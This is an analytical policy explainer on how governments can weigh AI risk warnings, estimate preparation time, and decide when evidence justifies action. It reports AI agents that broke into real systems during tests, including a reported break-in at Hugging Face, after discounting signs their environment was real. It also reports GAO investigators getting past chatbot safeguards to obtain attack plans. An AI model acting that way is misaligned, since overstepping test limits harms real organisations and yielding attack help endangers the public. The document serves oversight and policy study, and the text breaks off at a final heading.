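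Officials learned more from these cases than they would have from another high score on a cyber range. The cases showed that the models could get into some real systems, and that a test could become an attack if its designers made a mistake. Anthropic's own review in September concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Several companies had such incidents, which suggests a problem with how the industry runs tests, and perhaps with how it trains models, rather than carelessness by one team.

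The Hugging Face break-in also shows a problem with relying on developers for reports, because the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. A 24-hour deadline has no effect until a company knows it has an incident to report, so a warning system also needs a way for victims to report what they see. No one was seriously harmed, so neither case clearly fits California's definition of a critical safety incident. To qualify without such harm, the agents would have had to deceive their own developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Both cases would be obvious candidates for a system that counted near misses and covered models in testing.

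Government investigators can also produce signals by testing AI systems themselves. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as users planning a mass-casualty attack with explosives on two of the chatbots, and an attack on the electricity grid on the other two. All four at first refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, MeriTalk reports. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

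That is good evidence that a determined person can get past the safeguards on popular chatbots, but much weaker evidence of uplift. The investigators added outside sources and their own experience to the chatbots' answers, and the published account does not compare their plans with ones made without AI. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details had come from. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the chatbots. It also did not carry out the plans, and it noted that a real attack would depend on much more than information.

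### Weighing a signal

An official who receives an alarming report can start by asking how the source knows. A developer with records of an attack on its own servers is better placed to know what happened than a commentator who has read about it. But even the developer sees only part of what happened. Anthropic could observe what the spies asked Claude to do, but had less direct knowledge of what they did with the results.

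Repeated warnings add evidence only if their sources are independent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that models capable of serious cyber attacks were months away from being widely available. This may be weaker evidence than five separate warnings, because the five governments share intelligence closely and may have relied on the same few tests. The break-ins during tests at different companies are better evidence of a pattern, because they involved different models and testing teams.

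The baseline for judging an incident is what would have happened without the model. State hackers were spying on dozens of organisations at a time long before AI, so the number of targets in the Claude campaign is weak evidence of how much the model helped. The share of the work that the model did and the number of people the group no longer needed are better evidence. Baselines also matter when reports increase, because a company that reports twice as many misuse cases as last year may have more dangerous models, but it may also have twice as many customers or better detection.

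Developers' motives are the most disputed part of their warnings. Some critics suspect that AI companies gain from frightening claims. Calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable, which may attract customers and investors, and any strict rules that follow might hurt smaller rivals more. CSET points out that companies may also report too little, hiding new capabilities from competitors and keeping quiet about incidents to protect their reputations.

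The same company might exaggerate what its model can do and also play down how badly it supervised a test, so officials should ask what it stands to gain from each claim. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign was embarrassing, because spies had misused its product, but it also advertised how capable the product was. Its admission that its agents had attacked real systems was more clearly against its interest, although the company may have hoped to earn credit for honesty.

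A hypothetical example shows how much a developer's motives matter. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer tends to exaggerate, and raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. An alarm from this developer should raise the officials' estimate only to about 18%. An independent institute then tests the model, using a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the test flags this model, the estimate rises to 64%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 5%.

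Now suppose instead that the developer is secretive. It never raises a false alarm, but it reports only half of its dangerous models. If it reports nothing, the chance of danger falls only from 10% to about 5%. A clean result from the same institute would lower it to about 1%. Outside testing is useful in both cases, provided the institute runs its own tests. If it only reads the developer's results and agrees with them, the estimate should hardly change.

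UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking skills, but not the idea that the model was unique.

A warning can be more believable if the recipient is able to check it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing AI companies that each receive private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it. If a company shares only the most alarming parts, its rival stops trusting what it is told, and even strong evidence may not persuade either company to act. Warnings are most credible when the rival could nearly verify them itself. The model is about companies, but governments are in a similar position. A developer has less reason to exaggerate to an agency that could test its AI system the following week, and less chance of hiding a danger from it. Governments therefore have a reason to keep skilled testers and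 secure computers ready even when no company is reporting anything alarming.

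## Estimating how much time is left to prepare

A warning from a developer or a testing institute helps only if enough time remains to act on it. Officials can estimate that time by looking at five events: the first model gains a dangerous capability, the government learns of it, the government decides what to do, rivals or open-weight models catch up, and hostile actors use the capability. Preparations have to happen after the government's decision and before the hostile use.

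### A worked example

Suppose a government needs nine months to replace vulnerable equipment. The timings in this example are invented, and months are counted from the day the first model gains the capability.

| Event (invented timings) | Month |
|---|---|
| First model gains the capability | 0 |
| Government learns of it | 1 |
| Government decides to act | 3 |
| Rivals catch up, and hostile actors can use it | 8 |
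| Government finishes preparing | 12 |

The government finishes four months late. To be ready by month 8, it needed to learn of the danger four months sooner, at month −3. No model had the capability then, so no test could have found it, and the warning would have had to come from a forecast.

Faster testing and decisions would not have closed the gap. Even if the government had learned of the capability on the first day and acted at once, it would have finished at month 9. It could instead have chosen measures that take five months or less, or started the slowest work before it was sure of the danger. If hostile actors had needed two months to use the capability, the government would have been only two months late, and a warning at month −1 would have been early enough.

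### When the capability appears and when officials find out

The best evidence on the first event is the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, then revised the figure to 4.7 months three months later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks of 16 minutes. Reaching about eight and a half hours would take five doublings, or 40 months at the original estimate and just under 24 months at the revised one.

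Officials may not hear of a new capability when it appears, because developers often use new models internally before releasing them. IAPS notes that developers never release some of these models, and that American testing agreements appear to cover only the ones that companies intend to release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, reporting the capability immediately gives the government three more months to prepare than reporting it at release.

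How long officials take to decide depends on the decision. In July 2026 the British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The joint Five Eyes statement on AI and cyber risk came 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and recommended measures that the agencies said were not new. A decision that needs new funding or a new law would probably take much longer.

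### How far behind the rivals are

To measure a rival's lag, researchers usually find the older leading model that it matches and count the months since that model's release. CAISI did this in spring 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gave each model an ability score θ and each question a difficulty score δ, and looked for the scores that best fitted the results under this formula:

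Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, the model seemed only about two months behind.

IAPS similarly put China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier, without giving a method. Most estimates of the lag for open-weight models are shorter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills. Epoch AI compares models on an index of general ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

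| Source | Comparison with the leading closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2026 | China's AI ecosystem | 7–8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, task length | 4.4 months |
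| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Private tests are a better guide to a threat because developers cannot train their models on the questions. The lag also depends on the skill tested. UK AISI found a lag of four months on isolated cyber tasks but nearly seven on its cyber ranges, which are closer to a real attack. It gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

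The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days a month later because no better open-weight model had appeared. An average over several releases is therefore safer for planning than the latest figure.

A lag in months can also understate the difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and observed that each month now contains more progress than before. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but on CAISI's scale the newest American model, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

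For cyber attacks, it is safer to plan on four months than eight, because anyone can download an open-weight model and China may have better models that it has not released. If the worked example used four months, the government would be eight months late and would have needed the warning at month −7.

Developers can try to lengthen the lag. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

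That doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did better than its predecessor. The removal probably gave defenders little extra time. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability, which still allows it to release a model as capable as those that already exist. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

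### From catching up to hostile use

Some criminals will lack the hardware to run a model even after its weights are published. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Open-weight models small enough to run on a single server are noticeably weaker.

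This is a modest obstacle for a state, and even a gang can rent access to a model from a hosting company. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models. Avoiding records with a host is harder for a gang because it needs its own hardware.

Some attackers do not have to wait for other models to catch up with the frontier. The Chinese state-linked group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, and a thief who stole a model's weights would have its capabilities the same day. The lag of open-weight models therefore helps estimate when a capability will become widespread, but the first hostile use may come much earlier.

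### The British forecast to 2027

Since tests may come too late, governments also publish forecasts. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is unusually easy to check because it uses British intelligence's standard probability terms, which correspond to numerical ranges. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "remote chance" 5% or less.

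| Forecast to 2027 | Term used | What would settle it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more effective and more frequent | Almost certain | Counts of AI-assisted attacks | The NCSC reported a marked rise from September |
| Growth comes from improving known techniques | Highly likely | Methods used in real attacks | Those attacks exploited known weaknesses |
| Attackers exploit published flaws sooner | Almost certain | Days from publication to first attack | Models can do it in tests |
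| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure | Unclear |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | An attack with no human decisions | In dispute |

The NCSC was most confident in its least informative forecasts. It did not say how much more frequent attacks would become, and they might well have become more frequent without AI. In January 2024 it had made a similar forecast, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years.

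The forecast about published flaws is more useful, because a software company can measure how long its customers take to update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This was research, not a criminal campaign, but it shows that a working attack can exist before users have any chance to update.

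The forecast about full automation has held up worst. Eleven months after the NCSC published it, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones by itself. The forecast was about real attackers, and people still made the important decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign. But OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without being told to. If such accidents count, the forecast has probably failed, though an official who counts only deliberate attacks could say it still stands.

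One failure would not make the forecast unreasonable, because events with a 30% chance happen nearly a third of the time. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely. The danger is that people might read "unlikely" as "safe to ignore". A hospital that did so would have dismissed a risk of roughly one in three.

### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026) is much harder to check. The heads of six agencies wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. They added that "the timeline is not years, it is months." New Zealand's NCSC said the reason was the models' ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

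The agencies gave no probability or end date and did not say what would count as a transformation, so readers filled the gaps themselves. Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, described models that could overwhelm government and business defences within months. The agencies did not go that far, and they did not forecast when such models would be widely available.

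The evidence so far supports the first part of the forecast. UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat its Zero Energy range, but two had done so by 1 December. This was a testing institute's expectation rather than the industry's, but it came from specialists who knew the range. There is less evidence that real attacks have been transformed, since the NCSC has reported faster and more frequent attacks of familiar kinds.

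The agencies could have made the statement testable without revealing secrets, for example by writing that an open-weight model was "highly likely" to complete The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts by the end of 2026. A water company would then have known roughly what to expect and by when, and outsiders could have checked the forecast afterwards. The vague version did suit every kind of organisation, and its advice on faster updates and tighter access was worth following anyway. But replacing old systems, which the agencies also recommended, can take longer than the months they said were left.

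### How past AI forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI progress mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

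Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

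Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now. The NCSC's forecast shows the same pattern, with real attacks changing more slowly than what models could do in tests. An official could therefore assume that capabilities will arrive earlier than the typical forecast, but allow a separate delay before people use them widely. That delay is less reassuring in security than in economics, because one capable group can do serious harm even if most criminals don't change their methods.

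Todd's results do not justify making every forecast more aggressive. Many of the misses occurred because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters did not know whether that would last. Because these misses share a cause, they are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of unrelated mistakes would be. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may also turn out too high.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

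A forecast can give early warning only if progress is fairly regular. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded even its faster trend. The institute could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly, which makes a lucky breakthrough at one company a less likely explanation for their results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two newer OpenAI models also succeeded on Zero Energy, which suggests a new, faster trend, although a set-up mistake made that test easier than UK AISI intended.

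Forecasters can update their estimates and still warn in advance if Mythos belonged to a faster trend, but if it was a jump, they would have missed it even by following the data closely. In the worked example, the government needed a warning three months before the first model gained the capability. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model one doubling ahead of the trend arrives 4.7 months early, almost two months before the planned warning. An official can allow for this by planning around the early end of the forecast range, though this produces more false alarms. The official would still have to decide whether such a forecast justifies expensive action.

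It is easier to forecast when others will match an existing model. In June 2026, Andrew Strait of UK AISI said that open-weight models might be five to seven months behind and could soon have cyber skills like those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, that lag would mean open-weight models match Mythos between September and early November.

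Kimi K3 was still well short in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released within the forecast period, and by Raschka's measure its general ability matches that of a leading American model from September. Moonshot's cyber test differs from the ones UK AISI used for Mythos, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% does not show whether the forecast came true. UK AISI could find out by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones and comparing its success rate with that of Mythos Preview.

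## Deciding whether uncertain evidence is enough to act

Officials who have a forecast, some test results and a few reports from developers may still not know whether a threat is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

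The dilemma is worse for threats that depend on future capabilities, such as loss of control. The same report finds robust evidence on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for these future threats it has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Officials dealing with cyber attacks mostly need to know how large the problem is, whereas with loss of control they may not even know whether the problem exists.

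### Acting early, waiting, or looking for evidence first

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, wants governments to act early. The report makes no policy recommendations, but he made some in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. He acknowledged that the future is uncertain but called the risks extraordinarily severe. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or release it, which would put the burden of proof on the companies.

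A group of 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warned that by the time the public can see how big the problem is, it may be too late to intervene, according to DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*.

The case for acting early is strongest when a mistake would be permanent, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. It is weakest on how much proof to require. For example, a strict panel of experts might have blocked the release of Claude Opus 5.5, while a more lenient one might have accepted Anthropic's limits on public use as sufficient.

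*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argues that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Waiting would protect the public from paying for rules against imaginary dangers, but the evidence can take a long time to arrive, as it did in the Boston laboratory trial.

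Casper and colleagues also object on historical grounds. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine missions before it exploded on its tenth, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. The Challenger example shows why a lack of accidents shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. The tobacco example is less convincing as a case for acting without evidence, because researchers already had considerable evidence that smoking was harmful. It better supports requiring companies to disclose what they know.

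Casper and colleagues want governments to start by requiring disclosure. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but consider it a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and that the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

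California's record suggests that disclosure rules are easier to enact. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

The sharpest dispute is about how much evidence a stricter rule needs. Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They found its milestones too vague to show when the standard had been met, and pointed out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it, and a policy that is hard to reverse does need better evidence than one that a government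 can easily drop.

Officials will get much of their evidence from people with a stake in the decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice of policies, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the choice. Both can supply accurate evidence, but an official who hears only from advocates may never learn of a cheaper option.

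Policies that produce evidence have unusually wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points on which AI researchers agree, backs more reporting by frontier developers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also back more reporting, although they doubt most predictions of catastrophe. They argued against extraordinary government intervention in a May 2026 essay, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes early warning systems among the measures that would help however AI develops.

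Reports and tests do not stop an attack. After collecting evidence for a year, a government would still have to decide whether the evidence justified spending money or restricting a model.

### Comparing the cost with the loss

A simple rule for that decision is to prepare when

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the threat, L is the loss if it arrives, e is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's cost. The left-hand side is the measure's *expected benefit*. Dividing C by L × e gives the break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost.

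Suppose, using invented figures, that a wave of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and water companies would cost £50 billion. A programme of faster software updates would cost £200 million and prevent a fifth of that loss, or £10 billion. Its break-even probability is 2%, because £200 million is 2% of £10 billion. Replacing old equipment would prevent another fifth of the loss but cost £5 billion, so its break-even probability is 50%.

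An official therefore doesn't need to know exactly how likely the attacks are. Two advisers who put the chance at 5% and 40% should both support the updates and oppose replacing the equipment. The rule also favours low-regret measures, because any everyday benefits reduce their effective cost.

The estimate of e deserves as much scrutiny as the estimate of p. If hospitals install the updates so slowly that the programme prevents only 2% of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20%.

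### How much a warning should change the estimate

A warning matters to this decision only as far as it changes the probability. Suppose officials initially estimate a 5% chance that the attacks are coming, and their test gives a warning for 80% of real threats (its *hit rate*) and 10% of harmless cases (its *false-alarm rate*).

Suppose 5% of suspected threats are real, and a test detects 80% of real threats but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. In 1,000 cases, the test would detect 40 of the 50 real threats and give 95 false alarms among the other 950. Of the 135 warnings, 40 would be correct, so one warning raises the probability that a threat is real from 5% to about 30%. A second, independent warning with the same accuracy raises it to about 77%.

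| Evidence | Probability of the threat | Expected benefit of either measure | Updates (£200 million) | New equipment (£5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | £500 million | Worth it | Not worth it |
| One test, no warning | 1.2% | about £116 million | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| One warning | 30% | about £3 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Two independent warnings | 77% | about £7.7 billion | Worth it | Worth it |

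One warning justifies the updates, but the new equipment is worth buying only after a second. The updates were already worth buying at 5%, so only a test that gives no warning would change that decision. An official can therefore work out before paying for a test whether any result would change the decision.

If a second agency bases its warning on the first agency's results, the probability is still 30%. A government that counted the two warnings as separate evidence would spend £5 billion for an expected benefit of about £3 billion.

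Partial overlap can be nearly as misleading. If there is an even chance that the second agency is just repeating the first, its warning raises the probability to only about 41%, and the equipment is still not worth buying. Two testing institutes could easily overlap this way if they used the same benchmark or both relied on the developer's advice about how to run its model.

### Where the rule breaks down

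#### Nobody may know the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses. Insurers can study past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of a large asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has comparable data or a reliable model for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Averaging the estimates does not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

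*Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that analysts cannot list every event that might happen. If so, a government that sums the expected losses from the threats on its list will leave out losses from unlisted threats, however carefully it estimates the others.

These objections are strongest against forecasts of extinction. The rule is easier to defend for cyber attacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that someone who distrusts all such estimates cannot be confident that restricting AI would make matters worse.

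Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends separating randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. You have evidence for a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls the *belief* in a star. You can rule out a star only on the two blank sides, so its *plausibility* is four in six. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance, which a single probability would not show.

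An analyst can apply the same method to the rule. Suppose the evidence for an attack supports a belief of 4%, the evidence against it supports 36%, and there is no useful evidence for the remaining 60%. The plausibility of an attack is then 64%. The updates are worth buying even at 4%. The equipment is worth buying at 64% but not at 4%, so that decision depends on what the analyst doesn't know. For one analyst's assessment, the two figures are roughly lower and upper limits on the probability of an attack. Lohn warns that this can fail when analysts combine conflicting evidence from several experts.

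#### A large enough loss can justify almost anything

If the possible loss were £50 trillion instead of £50 billion, the break-even probability for the £5 billion equipment would fall from 50% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. As with the British likelihood floor, the decision would then depend on a number that nobody can estimate precisely enough.

A forecaster's past record may not show whether their estimates for rare disasters are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, so the second could overstate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone noticing.

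The rule can also give too little weight to catastrophes. It treats a 1% chance of losing £5 trillion as equal to a certain loss of £50 billion, although a country could recover from the smaller loss and might never recover from the larger one. A government could reasonably pay more than the expected benefit to avoid ruin, as a family does when it insures its house. It should state how much more it will pay, because otherwise it could justify any expense by calling a threat catastrophic.

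#### Waiting may be worth more than acting now

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and learn more. After one warning, buying the equipment would lose about £2 billion on average. The government could instead order a second, independent test and buy the equipment only if that test also gives a warning. This option is worth about £830 million on average, which is the most the government should pay for the test.

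Delay can remove most of that value. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a real attack would come before the delayed equipment was ready, and that the government would still pay for the equipment. The test is then worth only about £43 million. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can speed it up.

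Some choices also close off others. A government that delays the release of a model's weights can allow it later, but it cannot undo a release. This favours a short delay while testers finish their work, but the case for delay weakens with each extension because defenders and researchers cannot use the model in the meantime. Inaction can also close off options. For example, a government without trained testers cannot order a second test. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they need to start before such AI exists.

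#### The people who decide may not bear the costs

AI companies are unlikely to pay the full social cost of the harm their systems cause (Kolt, 2024). Suppose that an attack using a new model would cause a £50 billion loss, of which the developer would bear only £500 million, and that delaying the release would cost the developer £200 million and prevent a fifth of the loss. The delay would save the developer at most £100 million, so a company that considered only its own money would release the model even if it were certain the attack would happen. For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above 2%.

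Governments can also delay a release without enough evidence, because the official who orders the delay does not pay the £200 million it costs but may lose their job if an attack follows a release they allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the harm from restricting people's freedom is hard to express in pounds, and that the state owes the people affected a justification they could reasonably accept. By that standard, spending public money on software updates needs less evidence than banning open-weight models.

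When many organisations have to pay for protection, uncertainty can stop all of them from acting. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much would be enough, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Agreeing in advance on a trigger for action can remove some of that uncertainty.

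### A miss at Pearl Harbor and a false alarm in Iraq

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a failure to anticipate an attack. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Ten days before the attack, the navy sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning, but it named the Philippines and parts of South-East Asia as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which left them more vulnerable to bombing.

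Wohlstetter called the useful evidence *signals* and the irrelevant or misleading evidence *noise*. The signals pointing to Hawaii were mixed with far more noise at the time, though they look obvious in hindsight. Collecting more information might not have helped, because it would have brought in more noise along with more signals. The commanders' response also shows that people may prepare for the wrong threat when a warning is vague. A hospital that hears only that AI will transform cyber attacks could likewise spend its money on the wrong defence.

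In October 2002, US intelligence agencies raised a false alarm about Iraq. In a joint estimate, they judged that it had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

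The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories shows what can happen when analysts mistake one source for several. Nearly all the information came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question directly. He produced about 100 reports, and he had made the story up. By the reasoning in the earlier example, analysts should have kept their estimate of the probability that the laboratories existed near the level justified by one doubtful warning.

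The decision to go to war did not depend on the estimate alone, but the case also shows the value of waiting. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion. Continuing the inspections for several more months would have done little harm compared with starting a war that no one could undo.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures keep recurring because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders interpret it according to what they already expect. In his view, reforms do not solve this, because a change that prevents one kind of error tends to encourage another. American assessments of Iraq support this view. After the Gulf War of 1991, analysts learned that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. They were determined not to repeat the mistake, and in 2002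 they overestimated the programme.

A government that has just missed an AI threat will probably feel the same pressure to lower its standard of evidence. It can safely do so for software updates, where a false alarm does little harm, but lowering the standard for every response would repeat the mistake of 2002.

### Why false alarms wear people down

Even a fairly good warning system will often give false alarms when threats are rare. In the earlier example, the test detected 80% of real threats, but about 70% of its warnings were false. Its first three warnings would have roughly a one-in-three chance of all being false, and by then some hospitals might have stopped acting on its warnings.

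Lost trust makes the next warning less effective. If only half as many hospitals respond, the updates might prevent a tenth of the loss instead of a fifth, which would double their break-even probability to 4%. Mengesha notes that false alarms also create pressure to relax safety standards.

About an hour before the bombing of Pearl Harbor began, an American destroyer reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour. The fleet's commander waited for confirmation because earlier reports of submarines had proved false. Israel had a similar experience in 1973. It partly mobilised its army in May for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and in October it ordered a full mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

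Agencies can limit the damage from false alarms by giving a probability with each warning, so that hospitals can judge each agency by its record over many warnings. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence also helps, because a hospital that was asked to check its backups will forgive a false alarm more easily than one that cancelled operations.

Agencies can also lose trust when prevention succeeds and people mistake the warning for a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily fixing software that might misread the new date, and few serious failures followed. Critics called the effort wasteful because countries that spent much less also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that others had paid for.

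An agency can sometimes tell whether a warning was a false alarm or its advice prevented harm by looking at organisations that ignored the advice. Suppose intruders try the same attack on 250 hospitals. They get into ten of the 50 that did not update their software and none of the 200 that did. The warning was right, and the updates probably worked. If nobody attacks any of the hospitals, the agency cannot tell from this comparison whether the warning was a false alarm.

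## Setting the threshold for government review, and who sets it

Before a dangerous model exists, officials can settle part of the argument about evidence by agreeing on a *capability threshold*, the level of ability that will trigger a review. Then nobody has to debate what is enough to justify one while a developer waits to release its model. For the threshold to work, officials need something they can measure in time, and someone has to decide when a model has reached the threshold.

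### What a threshold can measure

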